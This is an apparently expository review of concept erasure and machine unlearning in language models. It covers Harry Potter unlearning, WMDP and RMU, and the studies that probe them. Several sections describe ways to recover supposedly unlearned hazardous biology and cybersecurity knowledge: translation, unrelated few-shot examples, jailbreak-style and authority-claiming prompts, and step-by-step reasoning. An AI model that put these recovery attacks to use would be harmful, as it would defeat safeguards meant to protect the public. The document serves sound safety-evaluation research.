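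Phrase boundaries show the difference between encoding information and using it. A linear classifier identified the start of a phrase from BERT's representations with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% from always guessing the most common label. Erasing this information did not harm BERT's word prediction, though BERT may have used it in earlier layers.

Erasing part-of-speech information from BERT mainly hurt its predictions of small grammatical words. When the word to predict was hidden, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". Of the four uses of a concept, these experiments come closest to testing naming. They do not test reasoning or recall of facts.

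### Erasing part of speech at every layer

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE at every layer of larger language models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They calculated the edit for the first layer, passed the edited representations to the second, calculated a new edit there, and continued through the last layer. The order matters because each edit changes the representations that later layers receive, so edits calculated separately on the original model might not fully erase the concept when combined.

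The next table shows how well the models predicted text after this method erased part-of-speech information from their representations. The unit is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The control removed random directions at each layer, and the last column shows a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

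| Model | No erasure | Random removal | LEACE | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Random removal had almost no effect, so these models evidently depend on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. But the two largest Pythia models did worse than the predictor that ignored context. Losing grammatical categories alone shouldn't make a model that bad, so the erasure probably disrupted other processing too. An earlier erasure method that doesn't account for correlations between features raised LLaMA 7B's figure to 3.24, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to greater collateral damage.

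Part of speech matters for almost every word a model writes, unlike a narrower concept such as vaccination, which matters for very few. Belrose and colleagues called for tests on narrower concepts and on behaviour. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) later used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and logical entailment from BERT, one layer at a time. Erasing negation at some layers improved BERT's performance on an inference test, apparently because it removed patterns that had interfered with the task. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* used LEACE and INLP on newer language models but generated no responses after erasure, so it can't show whether the models could still reason with the erased concepts.

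### Deleting the wrong features

The main objection to INLP is that the classifiers that choose its directions may use features merely correlated with a concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved under simplifying assumptions that this can happen even when the concept's own features already predict it perfectly. Their proof uses a classifier that maximises the gap between two groups. Adding a correlated feature can widen the gap, so the learned direction tilts towards that feature.

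Suppose the first coordinate of each representation encodes a person's profession and the second encodes gender. The correct direction to remove is (0, 1), but the learned direction is (0.6, 0.8) because profession and gender are correlated in the data. Two people with the same profession but different genders start at (1, 2) and (1, −2). Projecting out the learned direction moves them to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). A classifier that uses only the first coordinate gave them the same output before the projection, but its decision now depends on gender because their first coordinates have opposite signs.

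Kumar and colleagues also tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so removing it should not have changed their accuracy. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negative words such as "never". Whenever negation correlated with contradiction in the data given to INLP, repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation. Stopping early didn't reliably solve the problem, because in a synthetic test a few rounds of projection made a classifier more dependent on the concept than before.

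Later work suggests that some of this problem is specific to INLP. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared three erasers on three tasks. On two of them, INLP did less damage than removing random directions, so its results were not evidence that the model used the property. LEACE and projection along the difference in averages did more damage than removing random directions on all three tasks. Supplying the erased property again also restored more accuracy after these two methods than after INLP.

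LEACE trains no classifier, but it removes whatever covaries linearly with the concept's label. Texts about vaccination mention needles, children and clinics more often than other texts do, so the two groups' average representations differ partly for that reason. Deleting the difference would also remove some information about needles and clinics. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant called SPLINCE, which achieves linear guardedness while preserving the representation's covariance with one chosen task. SPLINCE can protect a task the developer has identified, but a developer can't list everything a general-purpose model should still be able to do.

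### Attempts at nonlinear erasure

Methods for removing nonlinear information often follow the same pattern as INLP but use more powerful classifiers. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a small neural network to detect the concept, then uses the network's gradients to move each representation towards a point where the network favours no label. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) targets a broader range of nonlinear relationships. It converts the representations into features in which many such relationships become linear, then removes the concept there in gradual steps. Stronger protection makes the representations less useful for other tasks, although the loss is smaller for models that separate concepts more cleanly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) finds that a concept becomes harder to recover as its method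 keeps fewer dimensions.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) extends LEACE to quadratic information, which would cover the product in the four-point example. The paper tests whether editing training data makes networks learn more slowly. Some networks did, but on one image data set all the two- and three-layer networks learned from more complex patterns that the edit had introduced.

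Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear classifier also destroys other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form. A 2026 proposal, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, gives a guarantee for erased representations if they are statistically independent of the concept and the original can be reconstructed from them once the concept's value is added back. The second condition limits how much other information the erasure can destroy.

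### Recovery in later layers

Even complete erasure at one layer may not last, because later layers can compute the concept again. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's layers and trained new classifiers on the layers after it. When the word was visible in the input, erasure in the first seven layers reduced the later classifiers' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, plausibly because BERT's representations still identified the word and later layers could recompute its part of speech. When the word was hidden, later layers recovered much less after early erasure. After erasure at the second layer, later classifiers were only 33 to 42% accurate, compared with about 32% for guessing the most common label.

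Other kinds of model show the same effect. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measured quantity, which reduced the share of its variance that a linear predictor could explain from 90% to zero. After a single attention step, in which the model combines information from different positions, the quantity was almost as easy to read as without the erasure. The study doesn't establish whether the model recalculated the same representation or formed a different one.

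Language models compensate for other kinds of internal damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was disabled, another made up for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same behaviour in several model families, but the repair was incomplete and varied widely between prompts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating parts were already counteracting the removed signal during normal operation, and that removing it only makes their effect visible.

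*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) recommends testing an erasure with classifiers trained before it when the goal is to learn what a frozen model uses, because neither those classifiers nor the model's later layers can adapt to the edit. Hiding a concept from someone who can train the model further is harder, and the paper recommends testing for that with classifiers trained after the erasure.

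*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) measured answers directly, so it comes closer to testing whether a model can use a concept supplied in the prompt. It removed the direction for the concept that each prompt's question depended on. Qwen, an ordinary language model, still gave 72% of its original answers, compared with 97% after removal of a control direction. The paper also tested Ouro, a model that passes its representations through the same layers several times. Removing the concept's direction only during the second pass left all 42 of Ouro's answers unchanged, and the paper concludes that the next pass rebuilt what was missing. Removing ten directions during the second pass left six of the 42, but those ten were the directions that best reproduced the whole representation, so removing them probably erased much more than the concept.

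## Forgetting Harry Potter, and asking the question another way

Unlike concept erasure, unlearning changes a language model's weights. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, an early and much-examined attempt with a harmless target, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter novels. Training the model had taken more than 184,000 processor-hours. Eldan and Russinovich say that forgetting took about one processor-hour, but they also mention half an hour on four processors, which is two processor-hours.

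### Predicting what a stranger to the books would write

Gradient ascent, which makes every token of the forget set less probable, gave poor results. Most tokens in a novel have little to do with its plot. If a character says "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", penalising "Harry" mainly damages the model's ability to interpret "my name is". After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the model assigned nearly all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", so lowering the probability of "Ron" would mostly raise that of "Hermione".

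Eldan and Russinovich therefore wanted to replace each token with the one that a model unfamiliar with the books would have predicted. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions in two ways and combined the results.

One estimate came from training the model further on the books. This "reinforced" model continued even a bare "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. A token whose score rises during this extra training probably has some connection with the books, so the following formula lowers it:

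v_generic = v_baseline − α·ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline).

Each v is a list of scores for the possible next tokens. The ReLU makes the formula lower only the scores that rose in the reinforced model. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. Suppose that from the original model to the reinforced one, the score for "Ron" rises from 10 to 12 and the score for "Jack" drops from 6 to 5. The new score for "Ron" is 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 and "Jack" stays at 6, so "Jack" becomes the target.

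The formula can fail when two names from the books are both plausible next words. If the original model scores "Ron" highest but the reinforced model, which predicts the plot better, scores "Hermione" highest, the formula lowers only the score for "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" further ahead. It also has little effect when a name is already almost certain, because further training barely raises that name's score.

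The other estimate came from altering the text. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, picked out about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the books and suggested ordinary substitutes. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". The original model's predictions on the altered passages served as v_baseline in the formula. The token with the highest score under the formula at each position became the training target.

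During the final training, the model read the original passages but learned to predict the new targets. After a passage that mentioned Ron and Hermione, for example, the target was "Jack" where the book had "Harry". Eldan and Russinovich wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic, so keeping the original names in the input mattered. Simply renaming Harry inside the model would have left the story intact, and a user could have swapped the names back.

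The substitutions could also teach the model nonsense, such as "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'". To limit this, the researchers excluded repeated appearances of a name within a passage from training.

### A score close to zero

To measure forgetting, Eldan and Russinovich gave the model 300 prompts that invited Harry Potter content. GPT-4 graded the continuations for "familiarity". A detail unique to the books counted five times as much as a general theme such as wizardry, and anything already in the prompt did not count. They also checked the final model's continuations by hand because GPT-4 made mistakes.

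Familiarity fell from 0.290 to 0.040 after 20 training steps and to 0.007 after 120. Scores on seven general benchmarks dropped by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The probability of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero, while that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model described him as a British actor, writer and director.

Both estimates contributed to this result. The formula without the substitutions reduced familiarity much less and failed on basic prompts. The substitutions alone could reduce familiarity just as much as the full method, but they lowered scores on the general benchmarks more.

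The model still leaked some knowledge of the books. It listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools, though it credited the school to another author's series, and it supplied the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich regarded this as knowledge anyone could get from Wikipedia. They published the model so that others could look for more leaks.

They also warned that Harry Potter might be an unusually easy target because the books are full of invented names. Non-fiction has fewer distinctive terms and more abstract ideas, and they did not know whether the method would work on it. In a chapter on vaccination, for example, replacing "vaccination" with "treatment" would leave the explanation of how a weakened germ protects people largely intact. The familiarity score measures naming and recall, not whether a model can reason with an idea.

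### Eight more tests of the same model

Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity score favored the method, since a high score requires the model to write the terms that the training had discouraged. They ran eight tests on the published model and used the familiarity score in the first four. They also used the score to compare the model with one told to act ignorant and to check related subjects.

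| Test | Result for the unlearned model |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish and Russian | Less familiar than the original model, which also did much worse than in English |
| Two prompts modelled on known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions) | Modest rise in familiarity |
| Opening lines of the first book, or a summary of the series, in the prompt | Rise in familiarity, and a smaller gap to the original model |
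| Further training on 8,000 sentences from the books | Familiarity close to the original model's earlier score |
| Trivia questions | Better than the original on short answers, slightly worse with two options |
| Linear probes | As accurate as on the original for easy questions, slightly less so for hard ones |
| Comparison with the original model told to act ignorant | Unlearning lowered familiarity further than the instruction did |
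| Related subjects | Familiarity fell in four of five, including English mythology and the making of the films |

The trivia result is the strongest evidence against the claim that the model forgot Harry Potter. The two-option questions required only the letter A or B, so the model could answer without writing any forbidden name. The short-answer questions required words, yet the unlearned model still did at least as well as the original. The unlearning used passages of narrative and commentary, and its effect apparently carried over poorly to quiz questions. But question format can't be the whole explanation, because the unlearned model had answered incorrectly when asked who Harry Potter was.

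Lynch and colleagues found that the unlearning generalised to some extent, with the unlearned model staying less familiar with Harry Potter than the original across languages and under the jailbreak prompts. But they measured a smaller effect than Eldan and Russinovich did. They measured familiarity at 0.09, or 77% below the original model's, whereas Eldan and Russinovich's figures imply a drop of 98%. The difference may be due to a different version of GPT-4 that gave higher scores.

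*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) prints selected answers to Russian questions in which a model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter identified him as a character in J. K. Rowling's novels. Who wrote the books is the kind of encyclopaedia knowledge that Eldan and Russinovich had already admitted could leak. The examples are compatible with the Russian results of Lynch and colleagues, who averaged over a whole set of prompts, because a method can reduce the average and still leave such facts easy to find.

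*The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argued that removing Harry Potter was harder than Eldan and Russinovich had reported. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) tested four models, including Llama 3.1, and four unlearning methods, using a program to search for prompts that elicit content from the books. It counts a leak whenever the model produces at least one correct reference. That standard is sensible for a copyright owner who wants no trace of the books, but one correct name is weak evidence that a model still knows the story.

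### Translation and unrelated examples

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested biology and cybersecurity, where the restricted material is real knowledge. They applied two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. LLMU combines gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model on ordinary text. They kept versions that scored below 20% on the forbidden subject but still did reasonably well elsewhere.

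They then translated the questions, replaced technical terms with common words and rewrote the questions as poems. They also put five answered questions from another exam subject before the real one. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. The last column counts only the questions that the unlearned model answered, first with the ordinary wording and then with the most effective change.

| Subject and method | Original model | After unlearning | Most effective change | Correct among answered questions |
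|---|---|---|---|---|
| General biology, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 39.6%, chemistry examples | 57.2% → 64.3% |
| General biology, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 37.6%, law examples | 34.2% → 42.4% |
| WMDP biology, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4%, Hindi | 59.4% → 48.6% |
| WMDP biology, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3%, mathematics examples | 29.6% → 30.4% |
| WMDP cybersecurity, LLMU | 46.6% | 1.0% | 17.8%, Farsi | 51.4% → 46.8% |
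| WMDP cybersecurity, RMU | 46.6% | 6.0% | 16.4%, technical terms removed | 33.6% → 27.4% |

All the scores after unlearning are below the 25% expected from guessing, mainly because the models often gave no usable answer. Dividing a score by the accuracy among answered questions gives the share of questions answered. For LLMU on cybersecurity, that share was about 2% in English and 38% in Farsi. Translation made the model answer more often, and its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed close to the original model's 46.6%. The English accuracy is based on only about 40 answered questions, which may have been easy ones.

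Doshi and Stickland report this case as an increase of 1,750%. The percentage is large because the score started at 1%, and the final score of 17.8% is still below chance. Each figure in the fourth column is the best of many attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. The most effective change lifted the score above 25% in seven of the twelve combinations of model, method and subject. None of the seven was in cybersecurity, and for Zephyr with LLMU, no rewording scored higher than the plain cybersecurity question.

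The examples from other subjects avoid Feng and colleagues' objection that a test may itself supply the missing information, because five law questions cannot teach a model biology. The questions raised the RMU model's biology score from 13.6% to 37.6% just by showing it that the expected response is a letter.

Rewording did less to undo RMU on the WMDP biology questions. When the Llama model answered, it was right only about 30% of the time, with or without the most effective rewording. Later training on ordinary web text restored the original score, which suggests the model had not really forgotten the material.

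The answer format can also hide knowledge. In a November 2026 study reported by Inc. Russia, Anthropic researchers compared the probabilities that 23 unlearned models gave to right and wrong answers. Fourteen of the models still gave the right answer a higher probability on most of the cybersecurity questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) recommends adding open-ended questions to multiple-choice tests.

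### Direct, reverse and indirect questions

A paraphrase usually keeps both the information given in a question and the fact requested. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, also changed the information given. One of their topics was the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which they divided into 25 facts. A direct question is how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question is which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An indirect question is how far into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred, so the model has to identify the event before it can recall the time.

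Each question came in many wordings, and a fact counted as forgotten only if none of them led the model to reveal it. Another language model graded the answers. Peleg and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget the disaster using data adapted from an earlier benchmark. They then repeated the unlearning with their own data, which contained direct and reverse questions but no indirect ones. The table shows the percentage of facts the model still revealed, so lower is better.

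| Method | Earlier data: direct | Earlier data: direct or indirect | Earlier data: reverse | New data: any question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 12% |
| PDU | 12% | 24% | 92% | 36% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a related but more stable method that makes forbidden answers less likely than they were in a reference copy of the model. PDU treats forgetting and retention as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn and JensUn++ train the model to refuse. Peleg and colleagues designed JensUn++, so its figures come from its developers.

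The RMU results show how misleading a direct question can be. After the model was trained on the earlier data, questions that named the disaster and asked for a detail recovered only 4% of the facts. Including indirect questions raised this to 80%, and reverse questions recovered every fact. The model had evidently learned to fail on prompts that resembled the training questions, but it still associated Challenger with the details of the disaster.

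JensUn and JensUn++ resisted every wording after training on the new data. That data included reverse questions, which can explain their success on those, but the model had never seen the indirect questions during unlearning. This is the strongest resistance to rewording among the results here, though the test covered only one small model and 25 facts about one event. We also can't tell from consistent refusals whether the weights still hold the facts.

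Unlearning a topic more thoroughly can also remove related knowledge. Before unlearning, the model could answer 44% of questions about the Challenger shuttle that did not concern the disaster, such as when the shuttle first flew. With the earlier training data, most methods, including JensUn++, reduced this to zero. Most of the models also failed to name the first letter that appears twice in the word "Challenger". Peleg and colleagues' new data included questions that used the same words in unrelated contexts, and average performance on questions about knowledge the model was meant to keep improved for every method except NPO.

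Unlearning methods that only make the correct answer less likely do not determine what the model writes instead. When Peleg and colleagues used such methods on facts about a living celebrity, some models wrote gibberish or damaging false claims.

### What the 84.3% figure measures

On 30 November 2026 Microsoft Research published *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a blog post about a joint study with the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In the news coverage that soon followed, eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported that the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts "in up to 84.3% of tests". The underlying paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, had appeared in August, and the figure has a narrower meaning there.

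The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU's invented authors, then used four methods to make it unlearn some of them: NPO, a simplified version of NPO, RMU, and a method that rewards plausible false answers. On ordinary questions, several of the unlearned models behaved much like a reference model that had never been trained on the forgotten authors. The adversarial test covered two of the forgotten authors, with 20 questions about each.

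A second language model wrote prompts in eight styles, including role-play, hypothetical questions, false claims of authority and requests for step-by-step reasoning. If a prompt failed, this attacking model revised and resubmitted it. A third model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

The 84.3% is therefore the share of responses that passed this threshold for the most easily attacked of the four unlearned models. Each model accounts for 320 of the 1,280 responses, so 84.3% is about 270 responses. The lowest share among the four models was 72.8%. Neither figure is the share of facts recovered, because each fact appears in eight responses and a response can count even if it reveals only part of an answer.

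A model that had not undergone unlearning leaked in 87.5% of responses. Unlearning lowered that rate by at most 14.7 percentage points, a poor result for methods that had looked nearly perfect on ordinary questions. But a model with no information about the two authors might also pass the threshold sometimes, by guessing or by repeating hints in the prompt. Running the same attacks on the never-trained reference model would show how often that happens. The automated judge was also imperfect, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on only seven of ten responses checked by hand.

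The style of prompt made a large difference. The Taiwanese news report *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026) gives an average of 86.6% for prompts that claimed authority or imitated system instructions, almost the same as for the model without unlearning. Multiple-choice prompts scored lowest, at 45 to 70%. A tester who used only those prompts would have overestimated the methods' safety.

Translation recovered little in this study. When the researchers asked the questions plainly in seven other languages, only 2.95% of the responses leaked. Doshi and Stickland had found translation to be among their most effective changes, but the two studies tested different knowledge. Doshi and Stickland's models had learned biology from a vast amount of text, some of it probably in several languages. The Microsoft model had learned about invented authors from a few thousand English questions and answers,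 and may have been poor at expressing those facts in Hindi or Arabic even before unlearning. A low leak rate in translation is therefore reassuring only if the model could answer the translated questions before unlearning.

All of this evidence concerns recall, even where the prompt asked for a role-play or an explanation.

### Facts that follow from other facts

A model may also be able to deduce a fact it no longer recalls, as in the earlier example of Carlos's visit to Philadelphia. To prevent this, a developer would also have to remove one of the premises, even though each may be useful elsewhere. If the fact follows from several separate sets of premises, the developer would have to remove a premise from each set.

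In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) examined this problem using facts from large encyclopaedic data sets. They found that related knowledge could make unlearning considerably less effective, even when the target fact seemed to be gone. Even related facts that the model held with low confidence could have this effect. They used a language model to judge whether unlearning had succeeded, and its verdicts closely matched those of human experts.

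Such a test can show that the premises are still available, but not whether the unlearned model would combine them unprompted, which is especially uncertain for a small model. Peleg and colleagues' indirect questions come closer to testing this, because the unlearned model itself had to get from "the disaster of January 1986" to Challenger. But that takes only one simple step, after which the model recalls the rest. Even deducing a forgotten fact from two others is a far more limited kind of reconstruction than arriving at the idea of vaccination from observations about cowpox.

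### When the model writes out its reasoning

If unlearning changes only a model's final answer, the model may still state the supposedly forgotten fact in its written reasoning before refusing or answering incorrectly. Scoring only the final answer would count this as successful forgetting.

Writing out intermediate steps can also help a model reach a fact that it fails to produce when asked directly. *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (2025) argues that step-by-step reasoning can accidentally recover erased content, and that evaluations based on forget-set scores miss this. A tester would need to read the steps to know which ability had survived. The model has recalled the missing fact if it simply states it partway through, and has reasoned its way there if it derives the fact from other knowledge.

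Neither case tests whether a model can use a concept that someone else supplies. For Harry Potter, a researcher could test this by explaining the rules of Quidditch to the model and asking who won an imaginary match. None of Lynch and colleagues' eight tests did anything similar.

### Unlearning one step of an argument

Researchers have also used unlearning to study whether written reasoning reflects how a model reaches its answers. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that Tutek and colleagues introduced in 2025. A model answers a multiple-choice question directly, then again with written reasoning. If the two answers agree, the researchers use NPO to make the model unlearn one step of the reasoning, then ask for a direct answer again. A changed answer suggests that the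 model had relied on the knowledge in that step even when it wrote no reasoning.

On a question about which object refracts light, the model chose eyeglasses, and its reasoning included the statement that eyeglasses are a great example. The model changed its answer after the researchers unlearned that statement. It also changed its answer when they instead unlearned an irrelevant sentence about how long something takes to decompose, so the first change may be weaker evidence for the method than it seems.

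Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran this kind of control on four sets of questions. Unlearning the real steps changed Llama-3 8B's answers to 36.3% of the questions on average, compared with 22.1% for irrelevant sentences and 24.7% for the real steps with their words shuffled. The meaning of a step therefore accounts for perhaps 12 to 14 of the 36 percentage points, and much of the rest comes from disturbance caused by the unlearning itself.

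The scoring rule makes accidental changes more likely because it counts a question as changed if the answer differs after any of five rounds of unlearning on any step. If each round had an independent 1% chance of altering the answer by accident, a question with a three-step argument would count as changed 14% of the time, and one with a ten-step argument 39% of the time. Real rounds on the same step are not independent, but longer arguments did produce more changed answers in the experiment, including when the unlearned sentences were irrelevant.

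This experiment comes closer to testing reasoning than the recall tests do, because it measures whether removing a piece of knowledge changes a conclusion. But a changed answer doesn't prove the model has lost the ability to draw that conclusion. The unlearned step sometimes contains the answer, as it did with the eyeglasses, and the model might draw the conclusion again if the prompt supplied that step.

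The difference between real and irrelevant steps was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that larger models may have more ways to reach the same answer, so removing one piece of knowledge matters less. They also used the learning rate chosen for the 8B model, so the larger model may simply have needed different settings.

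## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and how the low scores arise

Unlearning matters more for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network than for harmless knowledge such as the rules of Quidditch. Researchers usually measure success at unlearning hazardous knowledge with the WMDP benchmark. By late 2026, they had also examined the internals of many models with low WMDP scores to see what the unlearning had changed.

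### What the WMDP questions ask

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants first described the stages of an attack. For a cyberattack, these run from gathering information about the target to what the intruder does once inside. They then wrote questions an attacker might need to answer along the way, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

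A public list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so WMDP's questions cover knowledge one step away from the hazard. Li and colleagues distinguish general knowledge (ransomware is a kind of malware), more specialised knowledge (how to reverse-engineer software) and hazardous knowledge (how to attack a power grid). WMDP tests the specialised knowledge, on the theory that a model without it would also lack most of what an attack requires. The developers removed sensitive and export-controlled material. They also mostly left out defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures, because unlearning it would harm legitimate users.

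Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. They don't claim that a high score proves a model is dangerous, since it may know the facts without being able to combine them into a plan. TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge* reported when the benchmark appeared in March 2024 that GPT-4 scored 82% on the biology questions, though research at the time suggested it was no more useful to a would-be bioterrorist than the internet. The argument about low scores holds only if a model scores low because it lacks the knowledge.

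Most of the questions test recall, but some of the cybersecurity questions ask the model to reason about computer code or interpret a network packet, which is closer to reasoning with information in the prompt. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of question.

Even perfect unlearning shouldn't bring the cybersecurity score down to 25%. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a check of 128 of these questions by hand, which found 20 that tested nothing dangerous, such as which command changes a file's permissions. The model in that work, Gemma 2 9B, started at 58%. If it guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and kept its 58% accuracy on the harmless ones, it would score

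(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%.

If the model got every harmless question right, it would score 37%, so a score of 25% suggests that it has also lost the use of some ordinary computer knowledge.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues released an unlearning method with the benchmark, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It chooses one layer of the model and draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed throughout. The training then minimises the sum of two losses, each averaged over tokens:

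L_forget = ‖h_new − c·u‖² on hazardous text

L_retain = ‖h_new − h_old‖² on ordinary text

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

Here h_new is the representation at that layer in the model being trained, and h_old is the representation of the same token in an untouched copy. c sets how far along u the hazardous representations should go, and α sets how strongly training penalizes changes to the ordinary ones.

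For example, suppose each representation has two coordinates, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token at (1, 2) has a forget loss of 5² + 6² = 61. An ordinary token that has drifted from (3, 1) to (3, 2) has a retain loss of 1. With α = 100, that small drift adds 100 to the total loss, more than the 61 from the hazardous token.

If the training succeeds, hazardous questions all produce nearly the same large, meaningless vector at the chosen layer. Later layers then can't distinguish one question from another, so the model can't retrieve the right answer even if those layers' weights still encode it. RMU changes weights in only three layers, so the other 29 layers of Zephyr-7B, the open model on which Li and colleagues tested it most, kept their original weights.

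The original results looked good. Zephyr's score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, while its score on MMLU, a general exam, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Li and colleagues also reported that neither linear probes nor adversarial prompts recovered the knowledge. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author and director of the Center for AI Safety, told TIME he hoped unlearning would become "ubiquitous practice" in future models.

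Earlier methods struggled to remove knowledge unless the developer had all the training text that contained it, and nobody could collect every text that teaches a model about computer attacks. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes the benchmark as having a forget corpus and a retain corpus for each of biology and cybersecurity. RMU seemed to solve the problem of incomplete text too, since training on a sample lowered scores on questions about the whole subject.

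### What gradient ascent, NPO and ELM optimise

Gradient ascent, by contrast, works on the model's output and keeps pushing log P(y | x) down without limit.

NPO weakens this push as it succeeds. If r is the probability of a forbidden passage under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the reference copy, the loss for the passage is

L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive constant. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which equals 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 0.1, the factor drops to 0.18 once the passage has become ten billion times less probable. That sounds extreme, but a passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A passage of 100 tokens gets there when each token is about 21% less probable than before.

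Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), also specifies what the model should write instead. It asks the original model how it would continue a passage written by an expert on the forbidden subject and how it would continue one written by a novice. It then trains the model towards the probabilities

P_target(x) ∝ P(x) · [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)]^η,

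where η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model continues a sentence about Jenner with "cowpox" 60% of the time and "small" 40% of the time. For an expert the figures are 80% and 20%, and for a novice 20% and 80%. With η = 1, "cowpox" gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and "small" gets 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6, so the target probability of "cowpox" is about 9%. Further terms keep the model close to the original on other subjects and fluent when a prompt raises the forbidden one. The comparison resembles Eldan and Russinovich's use of a model trained further on Harry Potter, except that ELM gets both sides of it from prompts.

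RMU, gradient ascent, NPO and ELM all train the model to behave differently when given certain text. None of their losses measures what the weights still store. Deleting the knowledge would reduce the loss, but any other change with the same effect on the representation or output would reduce it just as much.

### Low scores without deletion

A model can reach a low WMDP score with all its knowledge intact. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's representations while it runs but leaves its weights unchanged, so switching off the intervention would restore the original model. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, slightly below RMU's original result, while the MMLU score fell by less than a point.

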